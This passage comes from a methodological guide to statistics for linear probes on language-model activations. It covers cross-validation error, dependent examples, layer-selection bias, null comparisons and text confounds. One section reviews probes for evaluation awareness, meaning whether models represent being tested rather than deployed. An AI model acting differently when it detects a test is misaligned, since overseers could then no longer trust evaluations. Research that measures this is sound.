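The error can be large. Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to simulated data close in shape to a probing dataset, with 90 examples and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. Intervals for the error rate that should have missed the truth 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, because the naive variance was too small by a factor of 2.65. To correct this, they hold out one fold, cross-validate on the rest, and measure how far the cross-validated error is from the error on the held-out fold, repeating the process over many random splits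 (200 in their simulations). They also cite a standard error designed for cross-validated AUC, but its justification is for large samples, and they consider it unclear how such results apply to small ones.

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds makes the problem worse if a researcher counts every fold as an independent observation. The naive standard error shrinks towards zero with more repeats, but the dataset still has only 100 examples. In simulations comparing two models at a nominal 5% false-positive rate, Zeng and colleagues found an average rate of 19% after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, rising towards 100% with more rounds. They also found that 204 of 210 biomedical papers from high-impact journals that tested such comparisons on fold scores had used a test that assumes independent folds.

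### When the examples depend on one another

So far, the 100 examples have been independent draws, but the rows in probing datasets often aren't independent. Suppose the 100 rows are 20 questions in five paraphrases each, and the model answers every paraphrase of ten questions correctly and every paraphrase of the other ten wrongly. Stratified folds will have ten correct and ten wrong answers each, but they will also scatter the paraphrases. More than 99.9% of test rows will have at least one paraphrase of the same question in the training data. A probe can then do well by learning to associate a question's topic, such as Peru, with wrong answers, even if the activations contain no general sign of error.

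Several tokens from one answer, or several turns from one dialogue, leak in the same way because they share a topic, a style and much of their context. This inflates the score most when all related examples have the same label. If a researcher asks every question twice, once for an honest answer and once for a lie, recognising the question doesn't reveal the label. Splitting such a pair between training and test data can lower the score, because the training example most similar to a lie may be the honest answer to the same question.

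Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity while ten people looked at pictures of faces and ten others looked at pictures of houses. They made 30 recordings from each person. A linear classifier with two-fold cross-validation told faces from houses with 82.4% accuracy. However, both folds contained recordings from every person, so the classifier could have been recognising individual people rather than what they were looking at.

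The researchers built two artificial classes, each with five of the people who had seen faces and five of those who had seen houses, so the difference between the classes had nothing to do with faces or houses. Over 1,000 such random divisions, the average accuracy was still 78.5%, and 90% of the results lay between 74.6% and 82.2%. The original 82.4% is just above that range. There probably was a real difference between faces and houses (p < 0.045), but an accuracy of 82.4% greatly exaggerates it.

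In a milder example, 19 people each looked at ten digits and ten consonants in two sessions and saw every symbol 18 times. A classifier trained within each session distinguished digits from letters with an average accuracy of 54.2%. Mixed classes of five digits and five letters gave 50.9%, so recognizing individual symbols raised the chance level by about a percentage point. A standard significance test, which treats every recording as independent, found an effect in 16 of the 38 sessions, but in only 11 when the researchers used the mixed classes as the baseline.

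The bias arises because each class contains only a few groups, and their averages differ by chance. The same chance difference then shows up in the test data, since the test data contain the same groups. Jamalabadi and colleagues derived the accuracy to expect when the classes don't really differ at all:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{2\left(\frac{K}{\mathrm{ICC}}-1\right)} .$$

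$K$ is now the number of groups in each class. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of within-class variance that comes from differences between groups. For a single coordinate with an ICC of 0.5, the formula gives 62% with two groups per class, 55% with ten and 52% with 50. These figures are modest, but a classifier can combine group differences across many coordinates. In simulations by Jamalabadi and colleagues, the bias grew with the number of dimensions and shrank with the number of groups. A probe on 4,096 coordinates and 20 questions has many dimensions and few groups, both of which tend to increase the bias.

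### Grouped folds

The simplest remedy is grouped folds, which keep all related examples in the same fold. With 20 questions, each in five paraphrases, each fold would get four whole questions, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones, so the folds would also be stratified. No test question has a paraphrase in the training data, so recognising questions no longer helps the classifier.

What to keep together depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

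| Examples share | Keep together | The AUC then estimates performance on |
|---|---|---|
| an answer (several tokens) | each answer | new answers, possibly to old questions |
| a question (paraphrases, repeated attempts) | each question | new questions |
| a dialogue (several turns) | each dialogue | new dialogues with familiar characters and topics |
| a character or topic | each character or topic | new characters or topics |

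In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the folds by dialogue. They had three chat models play 30 invented characters and talk about five topics, with four dialogues for each combination of character and topic. This gave 600 dialogues of 15 turns for each model. They trained a linear probe to identify the character from the activation just before a reply. They put two dialogues from each combination in each of two folds, and fitted all scaling and projections on the training fold. The AUC, averaged over the 30 characters, was 0.972 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.804 for Mistral-7B and 0.733 for Qwen-3-8B. For a comparison task with 1,000 separate sentences, they used ordinary stratified folds, which is reasonable because the sentences don't come from shared dialogues.

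Their grouping ensures that the probe could not score well by identifying a particular conversation. But all 30 characters and all five topics appear in both folds, so the AUC measures performance only on new conversations with known characters and topics. This matters for attributes that several characters share. Sun and colleagues also trained probes for the characters' emotions, with five possible emotions and about six characters for each. A probe could identify each character and assign the matching emotion, just as the classifier of brain activity could identify people. Only holding out whole characters would test whether the probe had found something common to, say, all the angry ones.

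Weckauff and colleagues mention stratification in their protocol but not grouping. They collected 500 self-descriptions in each of four question formats, such as a numerical rating or a choice between two labels. Responses to the same question could therefore have ended up in both training and test folds. If a model tended to call itself misaligned in one format but not in another, a probe could have scored well by recognising the format. An AUC above 0.9 at nearly every layer would be expected from such an easy cue, but it is equally compatible with a real representation of the self-description. Folds that kept each question or format together would help distinguish these explanations.

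Grouped folds remove the bias, but correlated rows still carry less information than independent ones. If 100 rows are ten tokens from each of ten answers and the ICC is 0.5, the variance of an average over the rows is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times what it would be for independent rows. The 100 rows are then equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be much too small.

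### Choosing the layer

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to probe, so they often try all of them and report the best. Suppose a model has 40 layers, every one with a true AUC of 0.80, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 40 estimates will average 0.865. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are usually strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected maximum falls to about 0.82, which is still above the true value. This upward bias grows if the researcher also tries several token positions, probe types and penalty strengths.

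Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer without the data used for the final score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to test whether hidden activations predict if a small language model, Qwen3-4B, will solve a programming task. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of the 444 tasks. Di Cicco took the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and considered 40 combinations of layer (29 to 36) and penalty strength (five values).

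Di Cicco used an outer split to set aside 20% of the tasks, about 89, for testing. On the remaining 355 or so, Di Cicco ran five-fold cross-validation for all 40 combinations, refitted the one with the highest AUC on all the training tasks, and scored it once on the test tasks. Scaling and dimension reduction also used only training tasks. Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure for 50 random outer splits, and the average AUC was 0.881.

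This number describes the procedure, not a single probe, because the chosen layer varied between splits. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. In a separate comparison, the layers' cross-validated AUCs ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878, so picking the layer with the best reported score would have done little harm here, but a researcher can't know that without checking.

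Each task contributed one attempt, so no task appeared in both training and test data. Di Cicco also checked whether the probe was merely detecting long prompts. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the part of every coordinate that length could predict linearly, again fitting the correction only on the training tasks, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.842.

Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 across the 50 splits understates the uncertainty in the AUC because every split reuses the same 444 tasks. The interval describes how much the average would change with another 50 splits of those tasks. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.881 from 178 passes and 266 failures has a standard error of about 0.018, even for a fixed probe, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.035, more than four times as wide.

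Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied a similar question in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Because they had several attempts at each programming problem, they took more care over dependence between samples. In their follow-up experiments, they kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold and calculated the AUC by comparing passing and failing attempts only within a problem, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising easy problems. But they state openly that they chose the layer with the highest AUC and reported that same score.

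This matters for their comparison with the model's own confidence. For DiffuCoder-7B, the best layer's probe had an AUC of 0.842, while a measure based on the entropy of the model's token predictions had 0.838. The entropy measure had no layer to choose, so it got no such advantage. With only 95 attempts at 19 problems, layer selection could easily account for the 0.004 lead, and Miglani and colleagues don't claim that the probe is better. The best layer was also unstable. In a separate comparison of six models, they reconstructed the curves from summaries of the results, and for five models the reconstructed curve peaked at a different layer from the original. The range of peak AUCs hardly changed, from 0.67–0.81 to about 0.68–0.82.

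## How well chance alone can separate activations

Chance can produce a much larger lead than Miglani and colleagues' 0.004. On some datasets, even a random direction can have an AUC above 0.9. To interpret a score, researchers need to know what score they would get by chance, which isn't always 0.5.

### Why separating the training data means nothing

Suppose a researcher has 750 labelled answers, each with an activation of 5,120 numbers. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the possible labellings of a set of points a flat surface can separate. For $N$ points and a linear probe with $m$ adjustable weights, including the intercept $b$, the number is

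$$C(N,m) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The points must be in general position, which roughly means that they don't line up in ways that random points wouldn't. Three points on a sheet of paper have eight labellings. With $m=3$ the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a straight line can separate the two classes in all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other.

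When $m$ is at least $N$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^N$, the number of possible labellings. A probe on 5,120 coordinates has 5,121 weights, so it can reproduce any labelling of 750 points in general position, including one made by tossing coins. A training AUC of 1 was therefore certain whatever the labels were. Even a probe with 375 weights could separate exactly half of all labellings.

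Scoring on held-out examples solves this problem, because a probe trained on random labels has an expected AUC of 0.5 on new examples. A theoretical bound can't replace this test. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a general bound to estimate that about 40,000 training examples almost guarantee that a probe on 4,096 coordinates comes within 0.05 of the best possible accuracy. That figure is far too low, because the paper multiplies the number of values one weight can take by the number of weights, instead of raising the first number to the power of the second. The corrected formula gives about 73 million examples. The bound covers the worst case, and probes often do well with a few hundred examples, but only test data can show whether a particular probe has.

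A held-out AUC of 0.65 on a small test set may be due to chance, especially if it was chosen as the highest across many layers. Even a reliable AUC of 0.95 doesn't show that the probe direction is special or that the model learned anything relevant during training.

### Four null comparisons

A null comparison repeats the analysis after removing something that the claim depends on. Four are common in probing.

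| Comparison | What the researcher replaces | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the pairing of labels with examples | Could labels unrelated to the activations give this score? |
| Control task | the real labels, with random ones fixed for each word | How well could the probe do by memorising words? |
| Random directions | the probe direction | Would an arbitrary direction separate these examples as well? |
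| Untrained network | the model's trained weights | Did training make the property decodable? |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general recipe for turning such comparisons into a test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that "found" responses to emotional scenes in a dead fish because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The researcher runs the null analysis $B$ times and calculates

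$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores at least as high as the real one}\}}{B+1}.$$

With $B$ null runs, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(B+1)$, so it takes at least 20 runs to get below 0.05. If none of 999 null scores reaches the real one, $p$ is 0.001.

### Shuffled labels and the best layer

In a permutation test, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels among the examples, reruns the whole pipeline, including every step that used the labels, and records the score. In the earlier example, a researcher used all the rows to pick ten noise coordinates and got an AUC of about 0.9. Shuffling the labels only after that choice would give scores around 0.5, so 0.9 would look highly significant. Picking ten new coordinates after each shuffle would give about 0.9 every time, showing that this way of selecting coordinates produces such a score even from noise.

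The shuffling also has to preserve dependence between examples. When all paraphrases of a question share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole questions so that the paraphrases still share one. Shuffling each paraphrase's label separately would remove the dependence that may have inflated the real score.

Repeating the whole analysis for each shuffle can take a lot of compute. With 1,000 shuffles, 25 layers and five folds, it means training 125,000 probes. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, avoids this with ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. The matrix depends only on the activations, so each shuffle requires just one multiplication, and the whole test takes seconds on a laptop.

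Selecting the layer with the highest AUC raises the AUC expected by chance. With 50 examples per class and no real signal, the AUC of a fixed probe has a standard error of 0.058, so an AUC of about 0.60 at a single layer would be significant at the 5% level. If a researcher tests 33 layers and their errors are independent, at least one layer will exceed 0.60 by chance 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the best layer's AUC averages 0.62 and must exceed 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level.

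Layers are correlated, so the right threshold is usually lower than it would be if they were independent. A max-statistic test finds this threshold without assuming anything about the correlation. The researcher shuffles the labels, applies the same shuffled labels to every layer, and records only the highest AUC. After repeating this with many shuffles, the researcher compares the real best AUC with these maxima. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, uses this test for a search over 1,089 locations in the model.

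Researchers can also choose the layer on separate data, as in nested cross-validation, or decide in advance which single number to test. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the peak layer's accuracy was on average only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than that of a layer chosen on other folds. A difference this small can matter little for a strong result but still determine whether a weak one is significant.

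A small $p$ rejects only the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations. With 200 examples per class, even an AUC of 0.55 is significant for a fixed probe. The probe in the invented example, where the lies ended in a full stop, would easily have passed a permutation test.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffling removes every pattern that could carry over to test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels that do carry over. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a verb throughout. Such tags have no linguistic meaning, and a probe can only predict them by recognising words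 and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes grammar, because the network could learn almost any labelling of words.

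Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's first two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

This explanation implies that control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2. When they replaced its trained weights with random ones, control-task accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network. It would have stayed the same if the control task measured only a probe's ability to memorise.

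Li and colleagues also tried prompting, which trains a prefix to the model's input and uses the model's own output as the answer. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for logistic regression. But on the real task with an untrained GPT-2, prompting scored 13.1%, barely above always guessing the most common tag, while logistic regression reached 38.8%. Prompting therefore seemed to learn the most by itself when judged by the control task, but the least when judged by the untrained network. Selectivity is most useful as a warning that a flexible probe could have reached a high score by memorising.

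### Untrained networks

Alain and Bengio's digit experiment showed that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of BERT, an early transformer, on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes at every layer of the trained model predicted whether a review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and random layers preserve enough of that difference for a probe to detect.

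For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. This comparison measures how much information training added. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already available from the words.

Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. In a test on the small model Pythia-160m, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. With random layers above the trained embeddings, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. Most of the location information that the probes recovered was therefore already in the embeddings, although the final layers added some.

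The result is much clearer for truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes four kinds of probe trained on true and false statements about animals, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. All four had an AUC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, so training made the classes separable. But this comparison can't show whether the probes detect truth or how likely the wording is, because an untrained model's activations wouldn't separate likely wording from unlikely wording either. Marks and Tegmark found that likelihood and truth were strongly correlated in some datasets.

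### Random directions

A researcher can test whether a probe direction separates examples better than chance by scoring the same examples with random directions. This comparison matters most in a transfer test, where the probe was trained on other data, because a probe trained on the same kind of data should beat random directions easily.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, derives how well a random direction should do. Let $\delta$ be the vector between the class means in $D$ dimensions, and $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the means averages $|\delta|^2/D$, and the variance averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/D$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all coordinates. If $d$ is the gap in standard deviations, then

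$$E[d^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

and the normal model converts $d$ into an AUC.

Suppose activations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the classes differ by 3 standard deviations on the first coordinate only. A typical random direction has $d$ of about 0.05, and 95% of random directions have AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Multiplying the first coordinate by 64 leaves the classes 3 standard deviations apart on it, so the best probe is no better than before. But the first coordinate now has about as much variance as all the others together, so it noticeably affects the projection onto nearly every random direction. Typical values of $d$ rise to about 2, half of random directions have AUCs below 0.12 or above 0.88, and 95% have AUCs between 0.03 and 0.97.

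A few high-variance dimensions can therefore make arbitrary directions look like excellent probes if the classes happen to differ along those dimensions. In Noël's data, $|\delta|^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ was 100 to 1,000 times larger than it would be if the separation were confined to one ordinary direction. The formula predicted an average AUC of 0.570, ignoring sign, and the observed average was 0.599. The formula didn't explain the differences between models, so Noël treats it as a rough guide.

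### The context-memory conflict study

Many fact-checking systems first ask a language model to split a passage into single claims. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) studied cases where the model replaces a statement in the passage with one from its own memory. Yen changed a year in the biographies of 176 well-known people and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split them into claims. When the instruction allowed corrections, 62 of 1,449 claims (4.3%) contradicted the passage in this way. The rate was at most 0.5% under five instructions that didn't allow corrections.

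Yen wanted to know whether the model produced the biography claims using the same mechanism as in ordinary question answering when a passage contradicts a memorized fact. Yen trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on 852 activations from NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, then applied the probes unchanged to the biography claims. One test compared conflicting claims with faithful ones. A matched control compared 108 claims that restored the original year with 62 that copied the altered one, all produced under the same instruction.

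The best AUCs were 0.94 for the first contrast and 0.98 for the matched control, both at layer 28, the last layer. A max-statistic permutation test over layers 8 to 28 gave $p = 0.0005$ for each, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. These results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear, because when Yen scored the matched control with 1,000 random directions at layer 28, the middle 95% of AUCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91.

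These two results are compatible. The permutation test kept the probe's scores fixed and shuffled the claims' labels, so it tested only whether scores and labels were related. A random direction with an AUC of 0.91 would pass the same test, because 0.91 is about nine standard errors above 0.5.

The small sample explains only part of the range. With 108 and 62 claims, 95% of AUCs would fall between 0.41 and 0.59 from sampling error alone. The rest must come from real differences between the classes that many directions pick up. The claims are very similar, since they all state years in biographies, so a few large differences could dominate their activations. Yen considers it plausible that high-variance directions separate the classes but did not test this. Two other findings fit this explanation. Probes trained directly on the claims had AUCs of 0.96 or more at every layer, even when they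 only had to tell two versions of the biographies apart. The range for random directions also widened further when Yen drew them to follow the claims' covariance, which favours high-variance dimensions.

Yen then compared the transferred probe with 2,000 new random directions of each of three types, using Holm's correction for 21 layers. This multiplies the smallest $p$ by 21, the next by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 was ever significant:

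| Random directions (Yen) | Adjusted $p$, conflicting v. faithful | Adjusted $p$, matched control |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Following the covariance of the NQ-Swap activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Following the covariance of the claim activations | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Yen also trained 100 probes on NQ-Swap with shuffled labels. With 100 shuffled probes, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.21 after multiplying by 21, so this test could not have given a significant result.

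The probe's performance was erratic across layers. On the matched control, its AUC was 0.91 at layer 19, 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. Before running the nulls, Yen had decided that the probe must beat them in at least half of the layers, and it fell far short. Layer 28 may still contain a real signal. When no conflict was involved, the probe at that layer separated claims that restated the passage from claims that added remembered details with an AUC of only 0.665, so it probably wasn't just detecting recall. But the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from only one layer and depends on how one draws the random directions.

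### Random directions in two studies of evaluation awareness

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a much narrower range of AUCs from chance alone. They looked for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts, each pair presenting a task once as a real user's request and once as an evaluation, and used it to score 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 real user requests. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model. Random directions, redrawn for each of ten runs, gave AUCs near 0.5 at every layer of every model.

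An average AUC near 0.5 would prove little, because every direction is as likely to be drawn as its reverse, and the AUCs of the two average 0.5. Yen's random directions were centred on 0.5 too. The narrow band of one standard deviation around 0.5 is more useful. Ten draws are too few for a precise test, since the smallest possible $p$ is 1/11, but the narrow band makes it hard to attribute an AUC of 0.7 to an arbitrary direction, even after choosing the best layer.

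Noël studied the same concept with different data and got a less reassuring result. The test set had 400 items, with multiple-choice questions about the test situation in one class and real user requests in the other. Noël re-examined directions that Archit Manek had built by averaging the differences between 204 pairs of prompts. To make meaningless directions, Noël reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences before averaging, then took the best layer for each direction, as for the original.

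For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190 away from 0.5, equivalent to an AUC of 0.69. The meaningless directions averaged 0.72 or 0.70 at their best layers, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts. Across four models and two formats, their distance from 0.5 was 70% to 116% of the published distance, and no model's published score exceeded theirs by two standard deviations under both formats. The two studies used different prompts and combined tokens differently, so a narrow null distribution in one does not imply a narrow one in the other, and each dataset and pipeline needs its own.

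A result can still hold after correcting for layer selection. Noël also reanalysed a study of 15 models that had reported higher scores for evaluation awareness in larger models. Choosing the best layer accounted for 30% of the typical score, but this share hardly changed with model size. Subtracting the contribution of layer selection lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

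## Surface features of the text that can produce the score

Ruling out chance does not show what a probe has detected. A language model computes its activations from text, so any property of the text can affect them, including length, punctuation and source dataset. Any such property that varies with the label can be a confound.

### How text features reach the activations

Researchers who decode brain scans have the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, add the condition that a confound must be reflected in the data. Features of a text are nearly always reflected in the activations.

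| Feature | How it can come to vary with the label | How it reaches the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset source | Each class comes from its own benchmark | Through all the features below at once |
| Template | The instructions differ between classes | Attention carries information from the instruction's tokens to later ones |
| Length | Lies are longer than honest answers | Attention spreads over more tokens, and template words make up less of an average |
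| Answer options | One class has two options and the other four | Tokens such as "(C)" and "(D)" occur in only one class |
| Vocabulary | "Not" is commoner in false statements | Every word's embedding enters the residual stream |
| Topic | The model gets more questions wrong on obscure subjects | Later layers combine related words |
| Last token | One class ends in a full stop | Its embedding is the vector to which every layer adds |

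Correct cross-validation does not rule out these features as the source of a high AUC. If lies are longer than honest answers in four folds, they are usually longer in the fifth too, so a probe that detects length does well there. Grouping the folds by question doesn't help either, because the difference in length is present across all questions.

Even an imperfect cue can give a respectable score. If a share $p_+$ of positives and a share $p_-$ of negatives contain the word "not", a classifier that checks only for this word has

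$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + p_+ - p_-}{2}.$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, the AUC is 0.75.

### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation for some observations. The paper uses one benchmark for each kind, with 250 items from each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction. Items in the first two benchmarks have four answer options, and those in αNLI have two.

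A logistic regression trained on the activations at the last prompt token, with stratified five-fold cross-validation at every layer, had near-chance accuracy in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A permutation test gave $p < 0.0002$.

Every prompt ended with the same words, "Your reasoning and answer:", so the layer-0 activation at the last token was the same for all 750 items. Information about the rest of the prompt can reach that token only through attention. Accuracy would therefore start at chance and rise with depth for almost any property of the text, including the name of the benchmark, so the rise does not show that the model gradually works out what kind of reasoning it needs.

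To find out what the probe had detected, Sahoo and colleagues residualised the activations. They used ridge regression to predict the activations from three suspected confounds (the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response) and kept only the prediction errors, or residuals. A new probe trained on the residuals had an accuracy of about 33.5%, against a chance level of 33.3%. They concluded that the original separation was entirely due to format.

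The conclusion does not follow, because source and label are identical in this design. Suppose the model had a perfect deduction detector, a coordinate that is 1 for deductive problems and 0 for all others. Every deductive problem comes from LogiQA, so a regression on source predicts 1 for LogiQA and 0 for the other two benchmarks. This leaves a residual of 0 for every item, ignoring a slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty. The same would happen to a coordinate that detected only LogiQA's vocabulary. Removing source removes the differences between the class means, which a linear probe mainly relies on, so accuracy would fall to about chance whatever the model does.

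Sahoo and colleagues concede that removing source may remove real signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. But controlling for response length may also remove real signal. The model writes its response after the activation, so if deduction takes more steps than induction, length is a consequence of the difference under study. Option count can't fully explain the score, because the probe was still nearly perfect on the 500 items with four options. The probe could have separated LogiQA from ARC by vocabulary, topic or reasoning.

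Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that knows only the number of options, which also looks wrong. Such a classifier can label every two-option item as abductive and assign all the rest to one of the other classes. It would get 250 items right in each group, so its accuracy should be 500/750, or 67%. A classifier that always chooses the same class would get 33.3%. The correct figure would have strengthened their case that format is an easy cue.

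They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time. They interpret this as a sign of a largely uniform strategy. However, with about 750 answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the written reasoning did vary with the benchmark. Vocabulary may again explain the variation, since reasoning about a science question contains scientific words.

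Finally, they steered the model by adding the difference between two class means to its activations while it retried up to 15 problems it had got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% with random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, so $p = 6/21 = 0.286$. With so few problems, one more correct answer changes the rate by at least 6.7 points, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

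The study shows that a design with one benchmark per class cannot distinguish format from reasoning, but not that format explains everything. Separating the two requires at least one benchmark that contains more than one kind of reasoning, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest comparing problem subtypes within LogiQA.

### Matching the classes

The most direct remedy is a dataset whose surface features don't vary with the label. In the invented example, asking for full sentences under both instructions removed the difference in punctuation, and the AUC fell to 0.50.

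Balance over the whole dataset doesn't guarantee balance within each fold. Suppose 25 of 50 lies and 25 of 50 honest answers are long. One test fold may contain ten lies, seven of them long, and ten honest answers, three of them long. The training data then contain 18 long lies and 22 long honest answers. A classifier trained only on length will label long answers honest and short ones lies, and get just 6 of the 20 test answers right. Stratifying the folds by length as well as label would avoid this.

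Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) warn in *The same analysis approach* that using cross-validation with traditional experimental designs can produce inflated or below-chance accuracies. They recommend running the same analysis on the design variables, on control data and on simulated data. For a probe, this would mean keeping the folds and the classifier but replacing the activations with, say, answer length. If length alone predicts the label, it could be contributing to the probe's score.

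*Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applies this approach to a classifier of binge drinking, with sex and recruitment site as the suspected confounds. The researchers predicted each confound from the brain scans, then predicted binge drinking from each confound. A variable can produce the score only if it can be predicted from the scans and also predicts the label.

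### Discarding examples until the classes match

If the data already exist, a researcher can drop examples until the confound no longer correlates with the label. Snoek and colleagues tested this on brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They wanted to predict sex from local differences in brain structure, but men's brains are larger on average. A classifier that used only brain size reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of about 0.8.

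To make brain size and sex nearly uncorrelated, Snoek and colleagues dropped 46% of the participants for one type of scan and 40% for another. The classifier often did better afterward, even though it had less data and could no longer use brain size. The dropped participants had tended to be harder to classify. In a simulation chosen because it showed the effect clearly, performance rose from 0.589 to 0.801, and the classifier got 75% of the discarded examples wrong but only 20% of the retained ones.

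The same bias could arise when a researcher drops long lies and short honest answers until the lengths match. Scoring the dropped examples with the final probe would reveal it. In simulations by Snoek and colleagues, discarding examples raised performance above the uncorrected level only when the confound explained little of the variation in the data, so the size of the bias depends on the dataset.

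### Regressing out the confound

Residualising keeps all the examples. For coordinate $j$ of the activation of example $i$, the corrected value is

$$x_{ij}^{\text{corr}} = x_{ij} - \hat\beta_j c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the confound, such as length, and $\hat\beta_j$ is the slope from a linear regression of the coordinate on the confound.

Estimating the slopes on the whole dataset can bias accuracy downward. If a dataset has 50 lies and 50 honest answers, and the confound coincides with the label, regressing out the confound from all 100 rows gives both classes the same mean on every coordinate, say 0. If the 40 lies in the training data happen to average 0.1 on some coordinate, the ten in the test fold must average −0.4. Any difference between the classes that the probe learns in training is therefore reversed in the test data. When Snoek and colleagues did this with 1,000 coordinates of pure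 noise, accuracy fell to 0%. Weaker correlations between confound and label produced a smaller bias in the same direction.

The solution is to estimate the slopes from the training folds only and apply them to the test fold. On noise, this brought accuracy back to chance at every strength of confound. On the brain scans, performance fell below the uncorrected level but stayed above chance, as expected if both brain size and local structure carry information about sex. *Family lexicon*, a study of brain responses to famous and personally familiar names, uses the same procedure to control for name length, and Di Cicco used it to control for prompt length in the code-correctness study.

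Fitting the regression inside the folds wouldn't fix the test by Sahoo and colleagues. Each test item's label can still be inferred from its source, so the correction would still subtract the item's own class mean. The problem is less severe when the confound and label are imperfectly correlated, but residualising still removes any real signal that the two share. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the original score was spurious.

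Linear regression can also remove too little. Suppose half the lies have 10 words, the other half have 30, and all the honest answers have 20. Length doesn't correlate with the label, but a coordinate that increases with the distance from 20 words separates the classes perfectly. Regressing out length leaves this coordinate unchanged.

### Text-only baselines

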